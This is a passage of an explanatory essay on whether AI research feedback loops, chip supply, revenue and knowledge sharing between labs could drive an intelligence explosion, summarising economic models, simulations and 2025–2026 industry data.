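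If σ is above one, enough AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by designing smaller and cleverer experiments. Acceleration then requires only that *r* exceed one. If σ is below one, the supply of chips limits research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. Software could then keep accelerating only if ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) were above one without any help from AI. In that case a fixed team of people could have set off an explosion alone, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

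They collected yearly data on staff numbers, salaries, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations. Their first analysis gave a σ of 2.58, which suggested that researchers and chips are good substitutes. Their second gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding chips achieves nothing.

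The two analyses make different assumptions about how much computing power an experiment needs. Over the decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and labs used far more of it per employee. If an experiment needs the same amount of computing power every year, this looks like labs replacing researchers with computing power. But the largest models also grew enormously, and if an experiment is informative only when it is close to the size of the best current model, the price of each experiment rose faster than salaries did. Labs still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power, as we would expect if they could not do without such experiments.

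Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. The number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run depends on this ratio, so their second analysis in effect treats that number as constant. They acknowledge that its estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The first estimate is also sensitive to how computing power is priced. A different pricing method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value of one.

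The study does show that much depends on whether ideas that work in small experiments also work in large ones. If they do, a lab can test a thousand ideas with the computing power needed for one full-size run. Ho and Whitfill propose finding out by experiment, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

Some evidence suggests that the best ideas need scale. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress in pretraining had been 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version of this pattern in an appendix, where better algorithms are useless beyond a certain point until the lab has more chips. But they also point out that labs may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models. A lab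 that could not get more chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the ones it had.

A lab with a fixed number of chips can still run more AI researchers if the software that runs them becomes more efficient. This adds another loop inside the lab, which could bring the total above one even if the main loop alone is below it. A METR experiment suggests that the extra researchers would soon have little to contribute. It compared agents with people at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents were cheaper at first, but after a few thousand dollars of spending in a run they found almost nothing more. This shows that running the same model for longer is a poor substitute for using a better one. However, the result comes from one task and one agent run, and a more capable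 model might keep finding improvements for longer.

### Why strong feedback still takes time

The Jones model is also weak when the number of researchers rises very quickly, because it sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. In the model, a lab with enough AI researchers would finish years of progress almost immediately. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not do that in five minutes, because experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

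In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord works out what follows from this delay. He calls the time taken by one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". It might be seconds for a change to a scaffold, months for a new method of pretraining, and decades for a new way of making chips.

In the usual equations, improvement is continuous, and an elasticity that stays even slightly above one takes *A* to infinity by a definite date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. If improvements instead arrive in steps that each take at least a week, only a limited number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* is finite on that date, however large the steps become. The curve then has no vertical asymptote, though *A* may still rise faster than any exponential.

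To reach an asymptote, the lab would have to fit infinitely many generations into a finite time, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. If generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, all of them fit into four years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used this example in 1985, imagining AI researchers who keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If generations instead take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the generation time still approaches zero, but the total grows without limit, so the lab never reaches an asymptote.

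The size of each improvement matters little compared with how fast the generations shorten. Ord shows that even small and diminishing gains can reach an asymptote if generations shorten fast enough and the gains add up without limit. If generations shorten too slowly, an asymptote is impossible however large the gains are.

Forethought's hypothetical lab reaches infinite efficiency after eight months because each doubling takes less time than the last. If each generation doubled the software's efficiency but none could take less than a month, growth would settle at one doubling a month. At that rate, efficiency would still rise about 4,000-fold in a year, although this would not be an explosion in the strict sense.

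Eth and Davidson accept that training a new model could take months, and suggest that a lab could shorten its training runs with more efficient algorithms. This would help, but an efficiency gain used to finish training sooner cannot also go into making the model more capable. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He describes a more plausible course in which growth starts at the exponential rate that people can achieve, speeds up as machines shorten each generation, settles at a much faster exponential rate, and then levels off.

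Ord's result also limits what Cunningham's condition can show. An elasticity describes the process over one stretch, but whether the process reaches an asymptote depends on its entire future path. A lab whose monthly growth rate went from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent would be accelerating, yet if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, the lab would never reach an asymptote. A measured elasticity above one is therefore good evidence that progress is speeding up now, but weaker evidence about whether it will reach an asymptote.

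### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

So far *C* has stood for both the ability to improve algorithms and the ability to do everything else. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version that separates the two. Narrow capability is whatever helps find better algorithms, and broad capability is whatever is useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so a lab's algorithms could improve faster and faster while its models improved at most other work at an ordinary pace.

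Broad capability accelerates as well only if better algorithms keep helping it about as much as before. Suppose the elasticities in the research loop add up to 1.2, which is enough for algorithms to accelerate, and each 1 per cent rise in *A* weakens its effect on broad capability by 0.3 per cent. The total for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so its growth slows. This could happen if better algorithms were enough to master tasks that can be scored automatically, but progress on other tasks depended on data the lab did not have.

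Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, because a computer can check many improvements to algorithms. But the acceleration might broaden, since a narrow system optimizing its benchmark scores might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

The choice of measure can create the same gap. Ord notes that if an AI system stopped making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between mistakes on them would go to infinity. Its percentage of correct answers would rise only to 100. The infinite score would not show that the system was good at other kinds of work.

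An acceleration can also be real but short. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts because AI is likely to help more with some parts of model training than with others. If two processes each account for half the cost and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can't fall by more than half. Amdahl's law limits a partly automated lab in the same way. Once AI has made that process cheap, further improvements to it barely reduce the total, and the acceleration ends.

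Some processes also have a limit on how much they can improve. If the code that runs on a lab's chips already uses half of their theoretical speed, research can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have much room to improve. A spurt could therefore last for weeks or for years, depending on which parts of the work AI can improve.

Forethought expects *r* to fall to zero eventually, as software approaches the best that a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson argue that this limit is probably far above the first systems able to automate AI research, since nothing suggests that human ability is close to the maximum. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, put a 60 per cent chance on such an explosion fitting more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than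 one year, and about a 20 per cent chance on it fitting in more than ten. These are guesses that depend on uncertain assumptions about *r* and experiments, but they suggest that even researchers who take a software explosion seriously think it will probably run out before it produces ten years' progress in one.

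## What changes when chips, data and revenue are counted as part of the loop?

Even if a lab's software research would slow down with a fixed stock of chips, the lab might still keep accelerating if the loop includes its sales and purchases, because the loop then produces chips as well as software.

More capable AI can lead to further gains in capability through revenue, data and chips. A lab can spend revenue on chips to train larger models, run more experiments or run more AI researchers. It can also buy data, such as practice problems for the later stages of training. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may be able to keep buying more of this later-stage data, and that AI could help make it, whereas better filtering of pretraining text looks like a one-time gain. AI can also improve the chips. AlphaEvolve already contributes to the design of Google's next AI chips, and later systems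 might help run the chip factories.

### Three loops that add up

Cunningham and colleagues write *Y* for economic output, *D* for data, and *T*, *E* and *K* for the computing power used in training, in experiments and in running AI researchers. They assume that 1 per cent more output pays for 1 per cent more new chips and data each year. Progress then accelerates without outside help if the strengths of three loops add up to more than one. The values in the last column are invented.

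| Loop | Strength | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better models find better algorithms, which improve the models | ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) ÷ (1 − ε(*Ȧ*, *A*)) | 0.3 × 1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Better models earn money for training chips and data | ε(*Y*, *C*) × [ε(*C*, *T*) + ε(*C*, *D*)] | 0.2 × (1.2 + 0.3) = 0.3 |
| Better models earn money for research chips, which help to find better algorithms | ε(*Y*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) × [ε(*Ȧ*, *E*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *K*)] ÷ (1 − ε(*Ȧ*, *A*)) | 0.2 × 1.2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.2 |

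The total is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1, so this lab's progress accelerates. No single loop could sustain that acceleration, and even the two strongest together reach only 0.9. Someone who tested each loop separately would see all three fade out and might wrongly conclude that the lab was safe from runaway progress.

The result is sensitive to how much more customers pay for better models. In the example, a 1 per cent rise in capability brings in 0.2 per cent more revenue. If it brought in less than 0.16 per cent more, the total would drop below one. If it brought in no extra revenue, only the software loop would remain, and the condition would be the same as for a lab with a fixed stock of chips.

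### One firm's revenue or the world's output

*Y* can stand for one firm's revenue or a country's GDP. This is another choice of boundary, and it greatly changes the numbers.

Cunningham and colleagues leave the full estimate to future work, but their figures allow a rough check of the loop through training chips. Ignoring data, the threshold is the same as for research productivity. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise revenue by more than about 15 per cent. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, revenue would have to grow at least ninefold.

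Anthropic's revenue rose by much more than that. It was running at about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025 and, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), reached about $9 billion by the end of that year and more than $47 billion by May 2026. But Anthropic was also adding servers, products and sales staff, and businesses were learning to use its models, so better models don't explain all of the growth. If better models alone would have raised revenue only sevenfold, the loop would fall short. Anthropic is also an outlier, since revenue at AI companies has typically grown about threefold a year.

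A loop that seems strong at one firm can be very weak for the economy as a whole, partly because a firm can grow by winning customers from its rivals, which doesn't by itself raise world output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three.

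Revenue is also an imperfect guide to what a lab can spend on research. Investors still fund most of the labs' spending, so labs can buy chips based on expectations about future models before those models exist. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that labs spend more on computing power as they win more customers, because they have to serve them, and that Anthropic's servers were not keeping up with demand. While a chip is answering customers' questions, it earns money for the loop but does no research.

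### Research sectors that speed each other up

Adding up three loops works for one lab doing one kind of research. But chip designers, software researchers and factory engineers also help one another, and the number of possible feedback paths grows quickly as more fields are included. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues built a general model of such a network in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026).

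The model describes the links with a matrix, which is a table of numbers. Here is an invented one with two sectors:

| | If software improves by 1% | If chips improve by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Software research speeds up by | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Chip research speeds up by | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Neither sector could accelerate alone, because 0.7 and 0.6 are both below one. But suppose software improves by 5 per cent and chips by 4 per cent. Software research then speeds up by 0.7 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5 per cent, and chip research by 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4 per cent. In each sector, the research speed-up is 1.1 times the initial improvement.

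That multiplier, 1.1, is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. If the improvements start in some other proportion, repeating the calculation moves them toward a ratio of five to four, after which each repetition multiplies both by 1.1. Because this eigenvalue is above one, growth speeds up in both sectors. If the sectors stopped helping each other, it would fall to 0.7 and growth would slow in both.

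For a single loop, the eigenvalue is the elasticity that has to exceed one. With more loops, the dominant eigenvalue differs from the sum of their strengths, but both always fall on the same side of one. For the lab with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the dominant eigenvalue is 1.06 and the sum is 1.1.

Davidson and colleagues find that automating research can offset the rising difficulty of new ideas because discoveries in one sector raise productivity in others, and because higher output pays for more research. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a similar condition in terms of money, saying that growth becomes explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

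Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, that assumes full automation of software research but automation of only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Within six years, growth reaches a singularity, a date at which the equations give infinite output. Bottlenecks do not change this result if further tasks are automated fast enough.

The other sectors need surprisingly little automation, which suggests that studying software alone could miss an approaching acceleration. The six-year figure deserves less weight because output cannot become infinite if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, as Ord's work on generation times showed. Epoch AI adds that researchers can work in parallel only if they can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results. In the same analysis, Epoch AI still expects automated research to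 produce a technological explosion, though possibly later.

### Wider loops take longer

An eigenvalue shows whether a process accelerates, but not how long each round takes. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought distinguished three types of intelligence explosion, which differ in how much of the supply chain AI improves. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Type | What AI improves | What each round waits for | Typical delay |
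|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms | Experiments and training runs | Weeks to months |
| AI-technology | Algorithms and chip technology | Designing, testing and making new chips | Months to a few years |
| Full-stack | Algorithms, chip technology and the number of chips produced | New factories, equipment and power supplies | Years |

Each type includes the improvements in the row above it. A full-stack explosion could therefore happen even if software research ran into diminishing returns, because more and better chips would partly offset them. It would begin more gradually, however. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) describes a software explosion as faster and harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories.

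Two invented loops, each starting with one unit of improvement, show how strength trades off against speed. A software loop has a reproduction number of 0.8 and takes three months per round. It produces more than four units in two years, but its total can never exceed five. A factory loop has a reproduction number of 1.3 and takes three years per round. It produces only four units in six years, but it overtakes the software loop in year nine and keeps pulling ahead.

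The weaker loop would therefore contribute most of the improvement for most of a decade. If AI could halve the time needed to build and equip a factory, the factory loop would overtake it after four and a half years. Robots and better planning might shorten the delays from construction and machinery, but better models alone would not shorten those from permits and local opposition.

In practice the loops also interact. A fast software loop can make models more valuable while the factories are still being built, and the resulting revenue can pay for more factories. Cunningham and colleagues still focus their calibration on software, partly because it is simpler and partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

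### Broad automation or automated research?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett put ordinary work, rather than research, at the centre of the loop in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They start with the sources of past growth. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that to private and public research. Roughly half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and the rest from things like better management and learning on the job.

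A 1 per cent increase in labour in general raises American output by about 0.6 per cent, an estimated five times the effect of a 1 per cent increase in research. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company with an AI that could do any job would therefore find most of its customers outside research. The larger economy could then reinvest its output in chips, power and more automation, and growth could accelerate without research becoming the main cause.

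Erdil and Barnett also doubt that research will be automated first. They judged that only six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job need nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others involve work such as handling samples or directing studies. By the time AI could do the whole job, it could probably do most other jobs too. They expect AI research on its own to run short of computing power for experiments. If researchers and experiments were only as interchangeable as workers and machines are in American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution is about 0.7, a software explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

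The claim about timing faces good objections. Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. AI researchers are expensive to employ, few regulations require a person to do their work, and a lab can try many bad ideas if it can easily find the good ones. The labs also know this job better than any other and have their own records of it to train on. So far, events support these objections. Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code when most executives elsewhere still reported no effect from AI.

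The growth figures are also less relevant to AI progress than to the economy. Research might account for a fifth of productivity growth across all industries and still account for a large share of progress in AI, where algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year. The most valuable use of AI also doesn't have to be the one that speeds up AI most. Automating every call centre would be worth a great deal of money but would help chip designers only through what that money bought.

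Their case is stronger on funding. Revenue from customers who use AI for ordinary work supports further investment, so a lab that automated only its own research would miss most of the economic loop. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues combines the two positions, with full automation in software and a little automation everywhere else.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance to the faster route, an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest on the podcast, puts the chance at more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

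### Chips, power and money in late 2026

The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so shortages have not stopped growth. But for the economic loop to accelerate through chips, this already fast rate would have to rise, and suppliers are struggling to meet current demand.

One company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures most leading AI chips. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes and CoWoS, the packaging method that joins processors to memory, were in short supply. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put the wait for equipment at eight months. Memory is also scarce. Parekh (2026), in *AI: TSMC, the ‘Fed of AI’, Eyes Memory*, quotes a report that TSMC is considering making advanced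 memory chips itself, at Nvidia's request.

A finished system needs every part, so a shortage of any one can limit output. In December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* listed optical components and circuit boards among the limits on output. Shortages of these parts can hold up finished chips even when there is enough silicon. An AI that doubled one factory's output might add very little if the next supplier could not keep up.

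Chips also need a site with permits, equipment and a large power connection, and empty land is not enough, according to Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's expansion. Anthropic is using five sites from several developers at once, partly because no single developer has enough sites like this. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

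The evidence on money is more mixed. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the expansion, about $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips and $15.2 billion for data centres. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, guarantees much of the chip debt, and Google supports the data centre leases. Lenders charged 5.75 per cent on the largest guaranteed portion and 8.5 per cent on the portion without a guarantee. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

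The Information argues the opposite, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate of up to $50 billion for each gigawatt of capacity, and total investment of nearly $7 trillion by 2030. Both views could be right, but about different companies. A leading lab can borrow cheaply if a giant supplier guarantees its debts, while a smaller cloud company may not find such a partner. The guarantees also shift risk to the supplier but don't remove it. If revenue disappointed, the contracts that now speed up the loop would leave the labs and their suppliers paying for chips that earned too little.

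A single lab can escape these limits for a while by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, so the leading labs can still take a larger share. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes how the two companies could do this because they earn more from each chip and can therefore pay more for it. But a lab that began with a quarter of the world's AI chips could at most quadruple its supply this way, by taking everyone else's.

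After that, it could add chips only as fast as the world made them. AI companies and their suppliers already invest nearly $1 trillion a year. If that doubled annually, it would reach $32 trillion in five years, roughly a quarter of the world's current output. Well before then, AI would have to make chips, power and buildings much cheaper, or make the whole economy much larger, for the loop to keep accelerating.

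## Can the whole field accelerate itself when no single lab can?

A lab that outbids its rivals for chips still gets many of its ideas from them. Its researchers read other people's papers, study competing products and hire staff who have worked elsewhere. If the self is a single lab, all of this counts as outside input, even when the lab's own earlier discoveries helped its rivals produce it. If each lab's gains help other organisations make advances that it can then use, the whole field could keep accelerating even if every lab would slow down on its own.

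In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences calculates when the whole field would accelerate itself even if no single lab could. The paper starts with a single self-improvement loop, which may contain people as well as models, and then connects several.

### Gain, closure, difficulty and delay

Burtsev measures capability by how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, so a model that does them for 1 per cent less is about 1 per cent more capable. Four quantities describe what follows from an improvement of that size:

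- Research gain (*a*) is the percentage by which research could speed up if nothing else in the lab held it back.
- Closure (χ, chi) is the share of that gain that gets through testing, approval and training and into a successor.
- Hardening (σ, which here has nothing to do with substitution between chips and researchers) is the percentage by which research slows because the easier improvements are gone.
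- Delay (τ, tau) is how long the improvement takes to come back as faster research.

The first three give the reproduction number:

reproduction number = χ × *a* ÷ σ

Suppose a 1 per cent improvement could speed up a lab's research by 1.5 per cent, but closure is 0.6, so only 60 per cent of that speed-up gets through. If hardening is 1, the reproduction number is 0.9 and gains fade. If the lab then clears its backlog of unreviewed code and closure rises to 0.8, the reproduction number becomes 1.2 and gains amplify, even though the models haven't changed.

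Closure is different from autonomy. Closure can be high even when people are involved at every step, if they check and adopt the AI's work efficiently. It can also be low when an agent works alone, if the agent's results never reach a training run.

The formula does not include spending. More chips or staff make research faster, but in this model they speed up the feedback and the exhaustion of easy ideas equally, so the ratio does not change. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that gains are amplifying. The formula also leaves out delay, but delay limits how fast gains can amplify. However much a lab spends, the extra progress from a gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each delay period. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, it can grow by at most 20 per cent every six months.

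Burtsev's simulations assume that research gets harder as a field approaches the limit of its current methods, so the reproduction number eventually falls below one unless a breakthrough moves the limit. Without any feedback, the simulated field takes 24 years to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broadly human-level AI, and 96 years to reach superintelligence. In one run with weak feedback, superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier even though the reproduction number never exceeds about 0.2. In another run, the number rises slightly above one and drops back well before AGI, and superintelligence arrives after about 25 years. A lab could therefore cross the threshold of one without anyone noticing a break in the trend.

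### Two labs that help each other

With several labs, a matrix replaces the single number. Each entry gives how much later gain one lab gets from a unit of gain at another, after allowing for rising difficulty at the lab that receives it. Here is an invented case with two labs:

| | From one unit gained at lab A | From one unit gained at lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Later gain at lab A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Later gain at lab B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

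Each lab gets only 0.8 units of further gain from each unit of its own, so alone its gains would fade. But if both labs gain one unit, each then gets 0.8 from its own work and 0.3 from the other's, for a total of 1.1, and the gains grow. This joint value is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, the same measure applied to research sectors in the last section. If each lab gets only 0.1 from the other, the joint value is 0.9 and the gains fade, even though nothing inside either lab has changed.

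The amplification can be hard to see from inside one lab. Suppose only lab A makes the initial gain, of size 1. The total gain across both labs rises to 1.1, 1.21 and then 1.33 over the next three rounds. Lab A's gain falls to 0.8, then 0.73, and doesn't get back above 1 until the eighth round.

Gains also have to flow back to the lab that shared them. For two labs that each reproduce 0.8 internally, the joint value is 0.8 plus the square root of the product of the two links between them. If lab A passes 0.5 to lab B and gets 0.02 in return, the joint value is only 0.9. If lab A gets nothing in return, the joint value stays at 0.8, however much lab B learns. A leader whose methods everyone copies does not make the field self-sustaining unless the copiers discover something the leader can use.

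The number of labs also matters. Four labs that each reproduce 0.8 and pass 0.1 to each of the others have a joint value of 1.1, while two such labs reach only 0.9. A field could therefore cross the threshold simply because more organisations joined it. This calculation overstates the effect of adding labs, since real labs often make the same discoveries and a fourth lab would probably contribute less than a second.

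### Why a wider boundary seems to raise the number

If no link is negative, widening the boundary cannot lower the measured feedback. Adding lab B preserves every route by which a gain in lab A leads to further gains there, and may create new routes, such as from A to B and back. The measured feedback for the labs together is therefore at least as high as for any one of them.

So even if every lab is below one, the field may not be. This result is also somewhat suspect, because it follows from the assumption about the links between labs and would hold for any data. Anyone who wanted a more alarming number could get one by drawing a wider boundary and leaving out the ways labs hold each other back.

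Burtsev's matrix allows no negative entries, so it leaves out the ways one lab's progress can slow another's. Labs compete for the same chips and staff. If a better model brings lab A more revenue, and lab A uses it to outbid lab B for chips, lab B's research slows down. Burtsev also gives each lab its own stock of undiscovered ideas, but in practice labs look for many of the same improvements. A method that lab A publishes may therefore help lab B while leaving it one fewer discovery to make. The link from lab A to lab B is the help minus the loss, and it could be negative.

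Suppose that each unit of gain at lab A produces 1.05 units there in the next round, while lab B, on its own, reproduces only 0.8. Lab B also copies lab A, and receives 0.15 units for each unit lab A gains. But when lab B improves, it takes customers and staff from lab A, which loses 0.1 units for each unit lab B gains. For the two labs together, the long-run rate is 0.95 per round, so gains eventually shrink. Lab A looks self-sustaining only when considered alone, though a gain at lab A would still grow for six rounds before it began to fade.

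The joint value can also mislead when labs harm each other. If two labs each reproduce 0.8 and each unit gained by one sets the other back by 0.3, the joint value is 1.1, the same as when they helped each other. But now the gap between them grows. If only lab A makes an initial gain, the total across both labs halves every round, while lab A's lead grows by 10 per cent. To tell whether the field is accelerating or one lab is pulling away, we would need to know whether each link between labs helps or harms, as well as the joint value.

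Evidence from other industries suggests that shared knowledge has substantial benefits. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a finding that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. But market value isn't research productivity, and AI labs compete for the same customers, which firms with similar technology don't always do. One AI lab's ideas probably help other labs make progress. Its chip purchases probably slow them down while chips are scarce, although those orders may eventually pay for factories that supply its rivals too.

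### Three simulated worlds

Burtsev uses the model to compare three ways of organising the field. All three start in 2026 from the run in which feedback is just strong enough to cross the threshold. The times are for the first lab or bloc to get there.

| | Closed labs | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction numbers of single labs or blocs | 1.00 for the leader, lower for the others | All below one | All below one |
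| Links | Weak | Strong | Uneven, giving a joint value of about 1.15 |
| Research effort compared with the starting run | The same | 20% less | 20% more |
| Delay | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| Time to AGI | 10.4 years | 9.8 years | 9.0 years |
| Time to superintelligence | 16.5 years | 12.6 years | 13.4 years |
| Interval between them | 6.1 years | 2.8 years | 4.4 years |

Global competition reaches AGI first because the blocs put more effort into research. The open ecosystem then overtakes it with a third less effort, because improvements circulate faster and more strongly. The closed labs have the shortest development cycles but are the slowest to reach both thresholds.

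All the parameters are illustrative, and the dates are not forecasts. Burtsev set the pace of progress without feedback so that AGI would arrive in 2050, which is in line with expert surveys but a decade later than even Erdil's median for full automation. The worlds differ in effort, delay and links at once, so the table can't show how much of the open ecosystem's speed comes from openness. Negative links might change the order. The simulations do show that the world with the most spending need not move fastest from AGI to superintelligence.

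### How far behind are the followers?

Nobody has measured the links between real AI labs. The nearest thing to regular data is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the first publicly available closed model to reach each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

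Other estimates are similar, though longer for some skills. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. Its *Open-weight models* gives about three months for October 2025, and six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag was four months on narrow tasks and seven on simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model has to keep a plan going over many steps.

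Public benchmarks may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the lag on private benchmarks is probably closer to the lag in general ability.

Developers now catch up with leading models much faster than they did in the early days of large language models. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of OpenAI publishing it in May 2020, but an open model that matched GPT-3, from Meta, took 23 months.

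A lag of a few months shows that a lead is hard to keep, but not how much one lab's discovery helped another, because a follower that worked everything out alone could lag by the same amount. At best, the lag gives a rough idea of the delay in Burtsev's matrix and little information about the strength of the links. It is also measured from the day a closed model became public, and as Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

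### How methods spread

Sometimes seeing a product is enough for rivals to build their own version. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about how it worked, yet several labs had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI relays a rumour that Anthropic built one in about two weeks. Once rivals know that a method works, they know where to spend their effort, and that may be most of what they need.

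Researchers take details of their work with them when they change labs. Labs poach each other's staff, and people move in both directions between richer and poorer labs. A commenter on *How useful is the information you get from working inside* argues that reading everything inside a lab would teach someone less than running experiments there and learning from the results. If so, a lab would learn more by hiring someone who ran the experiments than by reading a leaked document.

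A lab can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to train much smaller ones. The smallest scored 84 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97, but got less than half of R1's score on hard science questions. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, with smaller gains for abilities that depend on wide knowledge.

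Anthropic has accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. How much this helped is disputed. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that distillation contributed at most a small part of that model's strength, and credits Moonshot with doing ordinary things well at scale, from data to training environments.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet those two companies spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently could not just wait for others' results. Even after a follower learns a rival's method, it may need three months to train a model with it, and the leader keeps making progress during that time.

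For the field to accelerate itself, knowledge also has to flow back to the leaders. It seems to, since large labs still follow the academic literature and DeepSeek has published methods that make models cheaper to train and run. Open weights make this return easier. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reported that Moonshot had to stop accepting subscribers three days after launching K3 because it ran short of computing capacity. Releasing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines, and lets rivals study and modify it. These examples suggest that some knowledge returns, but they don't measure how much, and in the two-lab calculation a return of 0.02 and one of 0.3 lead to opposite conclusions.

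### Are the labs publishing less?

The leading American labs used to attract academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. By February 2024, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, top AI firms were asking staff to keep advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. In June 2026, The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was urging academics to publish more openly in response to the labs' secrecy.

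Several measures suggest that AI developers are becoming less open about their models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* notes that frontier labs have stopped reporting how many parameters their models have. The newsletter Analytics Drift reports that the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in one year. Developers released no training code for 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025.

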